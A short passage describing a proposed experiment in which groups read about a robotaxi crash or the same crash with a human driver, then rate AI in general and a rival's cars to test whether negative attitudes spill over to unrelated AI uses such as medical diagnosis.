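Two more groups would test the opposite direction. One would read about a robotaxi crash and the other about the same crash with a human driver, and both would then rate AI in general and a rival company's cars. If attitudes spill over, the robotaxi story would lower opinions of AI, including in uses unrelated to driving, such as medical diagnosis.
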